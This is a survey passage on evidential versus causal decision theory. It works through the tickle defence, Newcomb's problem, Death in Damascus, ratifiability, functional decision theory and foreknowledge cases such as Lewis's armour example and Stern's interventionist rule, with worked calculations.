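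According to the *tickle defence*, the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", and Susan can tell whether she has it. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of people without it have the craving. People with the craving have a 0.9 chance of smoking and people without it have a 0.1 chance, whether or not they have the lesion. Then 74% of smokers have the lesion, compared with 26% of non-smokers. Among people with the craving, however, 80% have the lesion whether or not they smoke. Once Susan notices her craving, smoking is no further evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT also implies that she should smoke.

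Ellery Eells extended this argument to Newcomb's problem. He assumed that whatever the predictor relied on can influence a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the forecast from its choice. The million is equally probable whichever choice it makes, so EDT favours taking both boxes.

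Neal objects that the players in Newcomb's problem all want money and believe the same things about the set-up, so one-boxers and two-boxers must differ in how they reason about decisions. An agent can't learn how she will reason by noticing a craving beforehand. Eells thought that a common cause couldn't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this would be true only if nobody made mistakes about decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many careful people do.

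### Deliberation that changes the evidence

Brian Skyrms found a further difficulty that arises even if agents know their own beliefs and desires. EDT favours one-boxing as long as the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001 ($1,000 divided by $1,000,000). In Skyrms's model, an agent gradually becomes more confident that it will do whatever currently looks better. The gap between these probabilities closes as the agent becomes certain of either act.

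An undecided agent sees a large gap and leans towards one box. As it becomes surer of this choice, the gap shrinks. When the gap reaches 0.001, the two acts look equally good and deliberation stops. The agent is then almost sure that it will take one box. CDT forbids one-boxing, so the theories still disagree.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) changes one of Skyrms's assumptions. In Huttegger's model, the gap closes because the agent keeps learning about its own inclinations, and it can close while the agent is still undecided. A tie between the acts is no reason to stop thinking as long as further thought might reveal something. The agent may lean towards one box at first, but once the gap is below 0.001 it starts to favour taking both, and it ends up certain that it will. For example, if the gap began at 0.98 and each round of reflection halved it, EDT's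 advice would change after ten rounds.

Meek and Glymour treated the choice as an intervention, which made it independent of the forecast. Huttegger tries to show how an agent could reach that independence by deliberating. But the agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can discover by reflection. Its choice would then still be evidence about the forecast at the end of deliberation, and EDT might still favour taking one box.

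Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't see itself as acting with "integrity", because it thinks that something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing its choice. This is a natural, if perhaps uncomfortable, position for an agent whose brain Nozick's visiting student has just measured. With the usual payoffs, self-knowledge also has to be nearly complete for EDT to favour two-boxing, because a remaining gap of two-tenths of a percentage point is enough for it to favour one-boxing.

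David Lewis objected to Eells that decision theory should also guide people who are only partly rational and can't tell exactly what they believe and want. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best version of each theory, and that imperfect agents may have trouble following CDT too. The tickle defence is also limited because, as Ahmed and Neal observe, an agent that already knows from its inclinations everything its act could reveal isn't in a Newcomb problem. The defence may make genuine Newcomb problems rarer, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do in one.

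### A predictor that uses ordinary statistics

Neal argues that someone with enough money and few scruples could stage Newcomb's problem today, although Ahmed has called it science fiction that no real person will ever face. EDT and CDT disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, and Neal thinks ordinary facts about people would be enough to predict their choices that accurately. Groups of people differ in most habits, so they very probably also differ in how often they take one box.

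The predictor first sorts people by traits such as where they were born, whether they have taken a philosophy course, their height and their brain volume. It then needs to know how often each group takes one box. Asking people what they would do is a poor guide, so the predictor stages trial games and bribes people to vouch for its accuracy. If the results don't let it predict as accurately as it told the players it could, it tries again with a lower figure. Eventually the figure it announces should be true.

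In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts what most of each group does, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. It can make the two figures equal, at about 77%, by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. Under EDT, the expected value is then $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

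The scenario works only if the players don't know too much. A player who knew that they were in the smaller group, and how the predictor treats that group, would know that the million was there, so under EDT they should take both boxes. Someone who doesn't know their group should still trust the 77% figure. Partial knowledge can change the figure without removing the conflict. In another example, the predictor is right 70% of the time, and some players know that they belong to a group containing 20% of the population but know nothing about how either group tends to choose. These players should estimate the predictor's accuracy at about 63%, so under EDT they should still take one box. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%, but Neal thinks many people would take one. Neal's case for taking both boxes covers only statistical predictors like these,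 since Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the player's thoughts.

### One forecast for everyone

Neal argues for two-boxing by way of a simpler case, the *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It fills the box for all players if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves it empty for all of them. Suppose the players come from Toronto and know that either 80% or 20% of Torontonians would take one box, but have no idea which. A typical Torontonian who takes one box should then be more confident that most others would do the same:

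(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. But every player in Toronto finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The usual objection to two-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, does not apply here.

A one-boxer could revive the question by comparing cities. If half of all cities are like the first kind of Toronto and half like the second, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. But here the difference clearly comes from where people live, and taking one box doesn't move a player to a richer city.

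Neal then returns to individual forecasts with the example of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry, any of which might be connected with how people choose. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Neal thinks a player who knew exactly how their choice was linked to the forecast would see that they should take both boxes, just as Susan should smoke. Since this holds for every possible link, a player who doesn't know the link should also take both.

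In reply to Pollock, Ahmed rejected the last step, so a convinced follower of EDT need not accept it. Neal's examples are more effective against the intuition that one-boxing is common sense. One-boxing is appealing partly because we imagine a predictor with uncanny powers, and it is much less tempting to give up $1,000 because of what someone might have inferred from a bowling score.

### Which theory should a government teach?

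Arguments about who ends up rich often leave unclear what it means for a decision theory to do well. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes scoring a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility people would have if a policymaker could get the whole population to follow d, perhaps through education.

Sjölander calculates the score with structural equations, which give the value of each variable as a function of its direct causes and of factors particular to each agent. To find the effect of a policy, one replaces the equation for people's decision theory with the theory the policymaker chooses, and works out what follows.

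Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, on which agents should maximise what they themselves would get. On CDT, as Sjölander defines it, they should choose the act that would have the best average result across the population. Suppose smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the other 40%, and that a person scores 1 for making the choice that suits them and 0 otherwise. If everyone followed CDT in this sense, they would all smoke and average 0.6, whereas they would average 1 if they followed personal decision theory and knew what suited them. Sjölander suspects that some writers have always meant something like personal decision theory by CDT. Lewis's version, at least, uses the agent's own credences about what its acts would bring about.

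Personal decision theory has the highest possible score if agents' beliefs are correct and the theory they follow affects them only through their acts. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because the predictor may detect which theory an agent follows. Let A be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and let Y be 1 if the forecast was two-boxing and 0 if it was one-boxing. The payoff is

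U = $1,000 × A + $1,000,000 × (1 − Y).

CDT and personal decision theory both recommend two boxes, and EDT recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would be higher if everyone followed CDT than if everyone followed EDT. The average payoff under CDT minus the average under EDT is then

$1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ,

so CDT does better only if Δ is less than 0.001.

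The result depends on what the predictor bases its predictions on. If it uses age and education, and the policy changes neither, Δ is 0 and teaching CDT leaves everyone $1,000 better off. The same is true of Neal's predictor if it collected its statistics before the policy began. If the predictor instead detects the new way of thinking and is right 99% of the time under either policy, Δ is 0.98 and teaching EDT leaves people $979,000 better off on average.

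Defenders of CDT can accept this result, because the policymaker acts before the predictor does. Teaching people to take one box would cause the predictor to fill more boxes, so CDT would recommend the policy if Δ were large enough. Sjölander's measure identifies which theory would be best for people to have, but someone already facing the boxes can no longer affect the forecast.

### Death in Damascus

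In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the agent expects to do. Gibbard and Harper described a case in which its advice depends on that expectation. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had always planned to find him, and Death finds him there. Now suppose the man knows that Death goes to the city listed in an appointment book, and that the book relies on very accurate predictions of where people will be.

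Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives survival a value of 10 and death 0, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of fleeing.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| The man stays | 0 | 10 |
| The man flees | 9 | −1 |

Suppose the book is right 99% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. EDT values staying at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 and fleeing at 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.9. The man will probably die either way, so he has reason to avoid the journey.

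Under CDT, the values depend on p, the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo:

U(stay) = 10p

U(flee) = 9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p

Fleeing is better if p is below 0.45, and staying is better if p is above 0.45. But p depends on what the man expects to do.

| Man's credence that he will flee | Credence that Death will be in Aleppo (p) | U(stay) | U(flee) | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.20 | 8.80 | Flee |
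| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 4.50 | Either |
| 0.99 | 0.9802 | 9.80 | −0.80 | Stay |

According to causal decision theory (CDT), the man should flee when he is nearly sure that he will stay, but should stay once he has taken this advice and become nearly sure that he will flee. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) object in *Functional Decision Theory* that he reasons as though Death could predict everything he does except his final decision.

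### Choices that still look best

Richard Jeffrey proposed that agents should make *ratifiable* choices. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent expects to make it. Jeffrey introduced the idea to bring EDT's advice closer to CDT's, and others have since added it to CDT. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that expects to take one box can see that taking both would pay $1,000 more.

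The man in Damascus has no ratifiable choice, because under CDT whichever option he expects to take has the lower expected utility. If he expects to stay, the expected utility is 0.1 for staying and 8.9 for fleeing, and if he expects to flee, it is −0.9 for fleeing and 9.9 for staying.

One response is to give him another option, tossing a coin whose result Death can't predict. Suppose also that fleeing has no drawbacks. Once he has decided to toss the coin, he should think Death is equally likely to be in either city. He then has an even chance of surviving whether he tosses the coin or just picks a city, so he has no reason to change his mind, and tossing the coin is ratifiable. This helps only if he has such a coin and Death doesn't punish people for using it.

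Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce argue that in cases like this, deliberation may properly end without settling on one act. The man's credences stop changing when his credence in fleeing is 0.449, because the two cities then look equally good. (Khan gives 0.474, but the payoffs and the book's 99% accuracy imply 0.449.) He may regret whatever he then does. Arntzenius counts this regret against the act's rationality, but Joyce does not. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

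Khan also tests whether Huttegger's model can reconcile EDT and CDT in Damascus. For a deliberating follower of EDT, staying looks better whenever

P(Aleppo | stay) + P(Aleppo | flee) > 0.9,

where "Aleppo" means that Death is there. With an accurate book, these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99, so they add up to 1. If reflection moves both towards their average of 0.5, the sum doesn't change, and the man becomes certain that he will stay. The follower of CDT ends up undecided, so the two theories still disagree. The EDT deliberator's final beliefs are also odd: he is certain that he will stay in Damascus, but thinks there is only an even chance that Death, who is nearly always right, will be there. Khan finds that the model can reproduce CDT's answer only if reflection follows a very particular route.

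Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett compare how far each choice falls short of being ratifiable. An option's score is its value minus the value of the alternative, both calculated on the assumption that the agent takes that option. Staying scores 0.1 − 8.9 = −8.8 and fleeing scores −0.9 − 9.9 = −10.8, so the man should stay. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores +1,000 and one-boxing −1,000. The proposal agrees with EDT about Damascus and with CDT about Newcomb's problem, a combination many people find attractive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Jack Spencer argues that in some cases it forbids an option that the agent will take and that has better prospects than any other. Rhys Borchert and Spencer argue more generally that solutions to unstable cases are hard to reconcile with two-boxing.

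*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends a different approach, *functional decision theory*. An agent who follows it treats its choice as the output of a decision procedure, and supposes that if the output had been different, an accurate prediction of the procedure would have been different too. The man then reasons that Death will be wherever he goes, and stays in Damascus. The same reasoning recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But if a procedure outputs "stay", it may be logically impossible for it to output anything else, just as a sum has only one correct answer. An agent who asks what would happen if the procedure output "flee" is then supposing something logically impossible. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that a full statement of their theory needs an account of such suppositions.

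## What should an agent do when it has news of the outcome?

In Newcomb's problem, the choice is evidence about something the agent can't affect. An agent with news from an oracle can instead know the outcome already, even though its own act helps to cause it. David Lewis described an example in a letter of March 1982, which Rabinowicz later published. Spending all you have on armour would greatly increase your chances of surviving a coming battle, but leave you a pauper. You also have excellent reasons to trust news from the future that you will survive, but the news doesn't include whether you bought the armour.

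Lewis wrote that he had "no idea" whether buying the armour would be rational, because there were "excellent reasons both ways". A two-boxer can resist one-boxing by pointing out that the choice doesn't affect what is in the box, but that reply doesn't work against buying the armour, because armour does keep soldiers alive. Lewis therefore thought that even convinced two-boxers might find the case puzzling, and he left cases like it outside his decision theory.

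### The pauper and the armour

In Gallow's version of the case, a prince is about to send a pauper into battle. The pauper has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour would cost his life's savings. He values surviving ten times as much as keeping his savings.

| | Survives | Dies |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the armour | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps his savings | 11 | 1 |

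Without news, buying is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and not buying is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, so he should buy.

Now an oracle tells him that he will survive, and he is certain that this is true. Gallow calculates the values using Strong Centering, the principle that if an agent actually does something, then what would happen if it did is whatever actually happens. Let c be the pauper's credence that he will buy the armour. If he does buy it, he survives, which is worth 10. If he doesn't, then the oracle was talking about a battle he fights without armour. The news says nothing about how he would have fared with it, so buying has its ordinary value of 9. Therefore

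U(buy) = 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c.

Not buying is worth 11 if that is what he actually does, and its ordinary value of 2 if he actually buys:

U(don't buy) = 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c.

The two are equal when 10c = 2, so the advice flips at c = 1/5.

| Credence that he will buy (c) | U(buy) | U(don't buy) | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.05 | 10.55 | Don't buy |
| 0.20 | 9.20 | 9.20 | Either |
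| 0.90 | 9.90 | 2.90 | Buy |

The news also changes c, because surviving is evidence of having bought the armour. Rabinowicz makes this point with a similar example in his reply to Lewis. If the pauper was undecided, with a credence of 0.5 in each option, his credence that he will buy should rise to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. It would end up below 1/5 only if it started below 1/37, or about 2.7%. So under CDT, almost any pauper who was seriously considering the armour should still buy it.

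Other theories give advice that doesn't depend on what he expects to do. A version of CDT that uses only the ordinary chances keeps the values at 9 and 2 despite the news, and recommends buying. EDT values buying at 10 and not buying at 11, because he is certain that he will survive either way, so it recommends keeping the savings. Rabinowicz notes that Lewis's formula would agree with EDT if Lewis had allowed anyone to apply it here. The formula uses the agent's credence in each result, given the act and a hypothesis about what depends on the act. That credence normally equals the chance, but here the news makes the pauper certain that he will survive.

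EDT's advice to go without armour depends on the pauper being very nearly certain that he will survive. Suppose the oracle is right 98% of the time, both about people who will live and about people who will die. The pauper's credence that he will survive is then about 0.998 if he buys the armour and 0.845 if he doesn't. The expected value EDT uses is 9.98 for buying and 9.45 for not buying, so EDT recommends the armour. It recommends going without only if the oracle is right more than about 98.8% of the time.

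If 100 paupers buy the armour and 100 don't, about 90 buyers and 10 non-buyers will survive. Suppose an infallible oracle tells each of these survivors the good news beforehand. Among those who hear it, the non-buyers do better, scoring 11 to the buyers' 10. Among all 200, however, the buyers average 9 and the non-buyers 2. The argument against buying is based only on people who receive good news, but the armour makes buyers nine times as likely to receive it.

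Gallow's answer to the puzzle is that the pauper knows he will survive, but not that he will survive *whatever he does*. Suppose you are watching a friend in his position. If the friend goes without armour and lives, buying it would have wasted his savings. If he buys it and lives, the armour very probably saved his life. In both cases he has chosen the better option, and CDT's changing advice reflects this.

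Gallow still thinks CDT is flawed because its advice depends on what the agent expects to do, but says that this flaw has nothing to do with foreknowledge. An ordinary prediction can produce the same pattern as the oracle's news. Suppose a fairy godmother, whose predictions are very reliable, has left you a cake in either Aleppo or Damascus, whichever she predicted you would visit. The more confident you are that you will go to Aleppo, the better Aleppo looks, and the same is true of Damascus.

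### Choosing which coin to flip

In another of Gallow's cases, the advice is against whichever option the agent expects to choose. The agent must flip either a black coin, which has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, or a white coin, which has a 2/3 chance of landing tails. If it flips the black coin, it wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. If it flips the white coin, it wins and loses nothing. Before the agent chooses, an oracle announces that the coin it flips will land tails.

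Let b be the agent's credence that it will flip the black coin. If it does, it will lose $90. If it flips the white coin instead, the announcement was about the white coin, and flipping the black one would have had an expected value of 2/3 × $90 − 1/3 × $90 = $30. So

U(black) = −90b + 30(1 − b) = 30 − 120b,

while U(white) is always 0. CDT recommends the white coin when b is above 1/4 and the black coin when b is below 1/4.

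An agent that was undecided before the announcement should now have a credence of 1/3 that it will flip the black coin, because tails is stronger evidence that it will flip the white one. The black coin is then worth −$10, so CDT recommends the white coin. But once the agent is nearly sure that it will follow this advice, the black coin is worth almost $30, and CDT recommends that instead. The agent's expectations undermine themselves, like those of the man who meets Death in Damascus, whereas the pauper's reinforce themselves.

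One argument for flipping the white coin is that the coin will land tails anyway. EDT also favours the white coin, because it values the black coin at −$90. Gallow replies that the agent can affect whether the coin lands tails, because it decides which coin to flip. If it flips the white coin, it turns down a good bet, and the oracle's announcement gave it no information about how that bet would have gone.

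This is harder to accept than Gallow's verdict on the pauper, because an agent that flips the black coin can be certain of losing $90. CDT never recommends the black coin to an agent that is certain of flipping it, but an agent following CDT can't settle on the white coin either. Anyone who thinks the white coin is plainly the right choice therefore has an objection to CDT. They could make a similar objection about Damascus, though, so the case supports Gallow's claim that the problem isn't new.

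Gallow makes this claim only about the best form of CDT. Foreknowledge does create a new problem for a version that uses only the ordinary chances. Someone who followed that version would always flip the black coin, and would also buy the bet on heads after hearing that the coin will land tails.

### Centred chances

Rabinowicz proposes a kind of chance, *centred chance*, that gives the results Gallow wants. Centred chances depend on what happens later as well as on what has happened so far, whereas ordinary chances at the time of choice depend only on the latter. If the agent performs an act, the centred chance of an outcome given that act is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent doesn't perform the act, the centred chance is the ordinary chance given the act and everything that happens independently of it.

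For example, suppose an agent can bet that two coins will land the same way up. The first has a 1/2 chance of heads, and someone will toss it whether or not the agent bets. The second has a 1/3 chance of heads, and someone will toss it only if the agent bets. The ordinary chance of winning is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. If the agent declines and the first coin lands heads, the agent would have won only if the second coin had landed heads too, so the centred chance of winning is 1/3.

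Jordan Howard Sobel had suggested a simpler definition, on which the centred chance is the ordinary chance whenever the agent doesn't perform the act. That would give 1/2 without taking into account how the first coin landed. Rabinowicz's correction amounts to what Gallow later called Causal Independence, the principle that things the choice doesn't affect would be the same whatever the agent chose.

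With centred chances, whether the agent should buy armour in Lewis's case depends on how likely it thinks it is to buy it. In Rabinowicz's version, survival is worth 100 and the savings are worth 10, and the chance of survival is 2/3 with armour and 1/3 without. The agent should buy the armour if its credence that it will do so is above 13/30. Rabinowicz found it strange that an act could be rational because the agent expects to do it, but he observed that Death in Damascus has a similar feature, which anticipates Gallow's main argument.

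Centred chance has proved difficult to define in general. Rabinowicz suggests that it is the value the ordinary chance settles at "at the end of time", but mentions a counterexample from Staffan Angere. In an infinite series of fair tosses, the chance of at least one head stays at 1 however many tails have come up. But every toss could land tails, and then the centred chance should be 0. Rabinowicz has no solution, but thinks the idea is clear enough to use. The flaw doesn't affect the calculations above, because the pauper and the two biased coins don't involve infinite series.

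### Learning the news before or after supposing the act

Gallow and Rabinowicz both have the agent take in the news first and then ask what would happen if it acted. *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock 2016) uses causal models to address cases with crystal balls and time travellers. On Hitchcock's rule, as Gallow presents it, the agent starts with the credences it would have without any evidence, supposes the act, and only then learns the news.

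The order makes no difference unless the news is about something that the choice affects. Gallow illustrates this with a case based on one by John Roberts. Two gifts from Santa are under the tree, one for the agent and one for its sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The agent has to put a decorative sticker on one of them, which won't change who gets which. An oracle announces that the gift with the sticker will be the one with the toy.

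Suppose that the four possibilities are equally likely at the start, and consider putting the sticker on the agent's own gift:

| | Agent has toy, sticker on own gift | Agent has toy, sticker on sister's gift | Agent has coal, sticker on own gift | Agent has coal, sticker on sister's gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| CDT: learn the news | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| CDT: then suppose the act | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
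| Hitchcock: suppose the act | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Hitchcock: then learn the news | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under CDT, the probability that the agent has the toy is 1/2 wherever it puts the sticker, so it has no reason to choose one gift over the other for it. Under Hitchcock's rule, the probability is 1 if the sticker goes on the agent's own gift and 0 if it goes on its sister's. So under Hitchcock's rule, as under EDT, an agent that wants the toy should put the sticker on its own gift.

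CDT's last step gives a probability of 1/2 to a world in which the announcement would have been false. This is consistent with taking the news into account, because the announcement depends on where the agent puts the sticker. If the agent had coal and put the sticker on its own gift, a reliable oracle wouldn't have said that the gift with the sticker held the toy.

Gallow argues for CDT's answer by imagining that the sister has to choose, and must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. If you could see inside both gifts, you would see that paying gains her nothing, whichever gift holds the toy.

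Among 400 families, with 100 in each of the four possibilities, half of those who put the sticker on their own gift have the toy, and so do half of the others. The perfect correlation appears only among the 200 families who hear this announcement, because the oracle makes it only where the sticker and the toy go together. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem can point out that people who take one box end up richer, but people who put the sticker on their own gift don't end up with more toys. Hitchcock's rule is right about what the sticker would show, but CDT seems right that this is no reason to put it in any particular place.

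The sticker case is also a problem for Meek and Glymour's suggestion that EDT and CDT disagree only about whether a choice is an intervention. Gallow points out that EDT would recommend putting the sticker on one's own gift even if the choice were an intervention, because the announcement would still make doing so evidence of the toy. So the theories disagree about what matters to a rational choice, however choices are caused.

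### When the news has more than one possible cause

Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* calls a choice *exotic* if the agent has evidence about its outcome. Stern accepts treating choices as interventions, but argues that Hitchcock's rule goes wrong when the news has several possible causes. Learning about an effect can make its independent causes evidence about each other. Suppose Fiona has food poisoning after eating lunch and dinner at different restaurants. If she learns that lunch was safe, she should become more suspicious of dinner, although neither restaurant affects the other.

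Stern applies this to a real statistical puzzle. Low-birthweight babies are less likely to die if their mothers smoke than if they don't, because low birthweight has several causes and smoking is less dangerous than some of the others. Suppose an oracle tells a woman early in pregnancy that her baby will have a low birthweight. Should she start smoking?

To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a dangerous condition affects 5% of pregnancies and always causes low birthweight. In the other pregnancies, smoking is the only cause of low birthweight, and it has this effect half the time. The baby's risk of dying is 20% with the condition and 1% without it, and smoking adds one percentage point in either case.

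If the woman supposes that she doesn't smoke and then takes in the news, she must conclude that she has the condition, so the risk is 20%. If she supposes that she smokes, the probability of the condition is only

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.095,

and the risk is about 3.8%. Hitchcock's rule and EDT therefore tell her to smoke. But smoking can't remove the condition, and it makes the baby less safe whether or not she has it.

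Under Stern's revised rule, an agent who learns that the birthweight will be low treats it as the result of an intervention, not of smoking or the condition. The news therefore gives her no evidence about the condition, whose probability stays at 5% whether or not she smokes. Smoking still adds a percentage point to the risk, so she shouldn't start.

Ordinary CDT gives the same advice without the new rule. The woman first takes in the news, which makes her more worried about the condition. She then considers what smoking would change, and it wouldn't change the condition. The birthweight case is an objection to Hitchcock's order of operations and doesn't affect Gallow's claim about CDT.

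Stern admits that the agent isn't entitled to *believe* that the low birthweight has an independent cause. Stern defends the rule by arguing that a genuine choice must be independent of everything the agent has evidence about, including future events, so a deliberating agent should ignore possibilities in which the choice isn't independent. Stern cites in support Frank Ramsey's remark that, for the person choosing, a present volition is irrelevant to any past event. But Ramsey's remark was about the past, and extending it to the agent's own future means ignoring much more of what the agent knows.

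Suppose we add to the example a medicine that lowers the baby's risk from the dangerous condition from 20% to 5%, and also slightly affects birthweight. Its side effects are worth accepting only if it reduces the baby's overall risk by at least two percentage points. A woman who is sure that she won't smoke hears that the birthweight will be low. She can be almost certain that she has the condition, so the medicine would reduce the risk by about 15 points. But on Stern's rule she must deliberate as though the condition still had a probability of 5%. The medicine then seems to reduce the risk by only 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points, so she should refuse it. The rule was meant to remove a misleading correlation between smoking and the condition, but it also makes her ignore good evidence that she is ill.

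Gallow objects to a different consequence. In Stern's first *future medical test*, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. The agent would enjoy smoking but would hate getting cancer. An oracle reports that a later test will show blackened lungs. Stern says that the agent should smoke, because its lungs will blacken in any case, and Hitchcock's rule gives the same result. Gallow adds the assumption that the agent is very confident that only smoking blackens lungs. The agent then doesn't know that its lungs will blacken whatever it does. If it smokes and dies of cancer, its choice will have caused its death. If it refrains, it will have good reason to think that the oracle was wrong or that it misunderstood the report.

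Stern also describes a version in which a gene can blacken the lungs while protecting against cancer. Given the news, not smoking is evidence of the protective gene, so under Hitchcock's rule the agent has a cancer-related reason not to smoke. Stern's rule removes this reason and recommends smoking. This would be good advice if the lungs were beyond saving, but the rule takes this for granted, and the agent needs to know whether it is true.

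Stern's rule does suit some ordinary decisions. Suppose a patient's lungs are already black, but the only available statistical model describes the state of the lungs *after* the decision to smoke. The patient can enter "black" in the model, but shouldn't treat this as evidence about a choice they haven't yet made. The rule correctly treats the lungs as fixed from outside. The case involves no foreknowledge, because the damage is already done.

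### Causation from the agent's perspective

Price rejects the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that the causal facts don't depend on what the agent knows. On Price's view, one thing causes another if an expert advising a deliberating agent would treat doing the first as evidence for the second. Causation is then related to the probabilities an agent needs for deciding in the same way that, on Hall's view, chance is related to credence. This means CDT and EDT can't disagree, because an apparent conflict between them would only show that someone was wrong about the causal facts.

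Price argues for this partly by finding a tension in Lewis's views. An agent is offered a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, and a winning bet on tails pays $50. An informant with a crystal ball says that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when the agent bets and about half the time when it doesn't. Given this information, betting on tails has an expected value of $49.50, and betting on heads has an expected value of $1. Lewis's remarks about inadmissible evidence imply that the agent should use the information and bet on tails.

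Now add the option of not betting. The informant's figure of 99% is conditional on betting, and Lewis insisted that CDT must not use probabilities conditional on the agent's act. Price argues that Lewis is left with three unattractive choices:

- If he recommends heads in both games, he ignores evidence that he says people should use.
- If he recommends tails in both, he abandons his own version of CDT.
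- If he recommends tails in the first game and heads in the second, adding an option that nobody would want changes which bet is better.

Gallow's version of CDT can avoid this. Let b be the agent's credence that it will bet. Its credence in tails is 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b), and tails is the better bet when this is above 2/3, that is, when b is above about 0.34. Not betting is worth nothing, so the agent can see that it should bet one way or the other. Once it expects to bet, CDT recommends tails, as in the first game. Price's argument is effective against Lewis, but it doesn't show that we have to abandon CDT for EDT.

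In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (2018), Price and Liu develop a more general dilemma from an example of Michael Dummett's. Dummett imagined finding that envelopes never contained a bill if he said "Click!" before opening them. Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for saying it. A defender of CDT will say that the contents are already fixed and the money is wasted. Price and Liu ask how the defender knows that saying "Click!" doesn't cause there to have been no bill.

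One answer is that causes never come after their effects. Price and Liu ask why a rule about time should decide what is rational, when the people who pay twopence keep avoiding bills. The other answer is that causes are whatever it makes sense to use as means to an end. Then the defender can't appeal to causation to show that paying is irrational, because the two sides would first have to agree about what is rational.

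Price and Liu accept that CDT's defenders can sometimes avoid the dilemma by showing that a strategy fails, without assuming anything disputed about causes. For example, if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, people who give up smoking to avoid cancer will get it just as often. Price proposes a similar test, in which we imagine assigning people to each act at random and don't count a correlation as causal if it would disappear. This test favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor could foresee a random draw. A predictor who relied on brain scans couldn't, so Price's view agrees with CDT about more realistic versions of the problem.

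The sticker is a harder case for the test. If a coin toss decided where each of the 400 families put its sticker, sticker and toy would be uncorrelated across all the families, but still perfectly correlated among those who heard that the two went together. Gallow reports that Price agrees with Roberts that putting the sticker on one's own gift *causes* Santa to have put the toy there. That conclusion requires counting only the families who heard the announcement. But those are the families whose stickers and toys matched, so selecting them would produce the correlation even if stickers had no influence. This is a good reason to reject the conclusion, but Gallow doesn't give it and instead assumes that Roberts is wrong about the causal structure.

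Price's view also oddly implies that once the pauper is certain he will survive, buying the armour no longer helps to cause his survival, because it is no longer evidence of it. Price supports a similar conclusion with an argument from Dummett. An agent can't know about an effect of its choice before choosing, because it could then choose in a way that made the belief false. That argument applies when the choice would settle the matter, as in the medical test where only smoking blackens lungs. But the pauper can't falsify the oracle's announcement by leaving the armour in the shop, since one unarmoured soldier in ten survives. And if he buys it and an arrow bounces off his breastplate, the fact that he already knew he would live seems a poor reason to deny that the armour saved him.

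Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, also defend the coherence of following CDT in such cases. They reply to Price and Nikk Effingham. Effingham imagines that his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. He argues that it would be rational for someone else to make the report false by tricking the present Effingham into believing that a war has happened, poisoning him with polonium and sending him back in time. According to Bourne and Caddick Bourne, both Effingham and Price rely on the claim that what an act causes depends on what the agent has reason to believe will happen. They think a follower of CDT can reject this claim and keep the theory's usual advice. Someone who follows that advice may miss out on a prize and look absurd, but Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that this doesn't make the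 choice irrational.

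## What follows if the choice was determined in advance?

*Determinism* is the view that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. If determinism is true, every choice was settled in advance, even though oracles may be impossible and real predictors make mistakes. For example, if an agent takes one box today, the arrangement of particles ten million years ago and the laws together entail that the agent does so.

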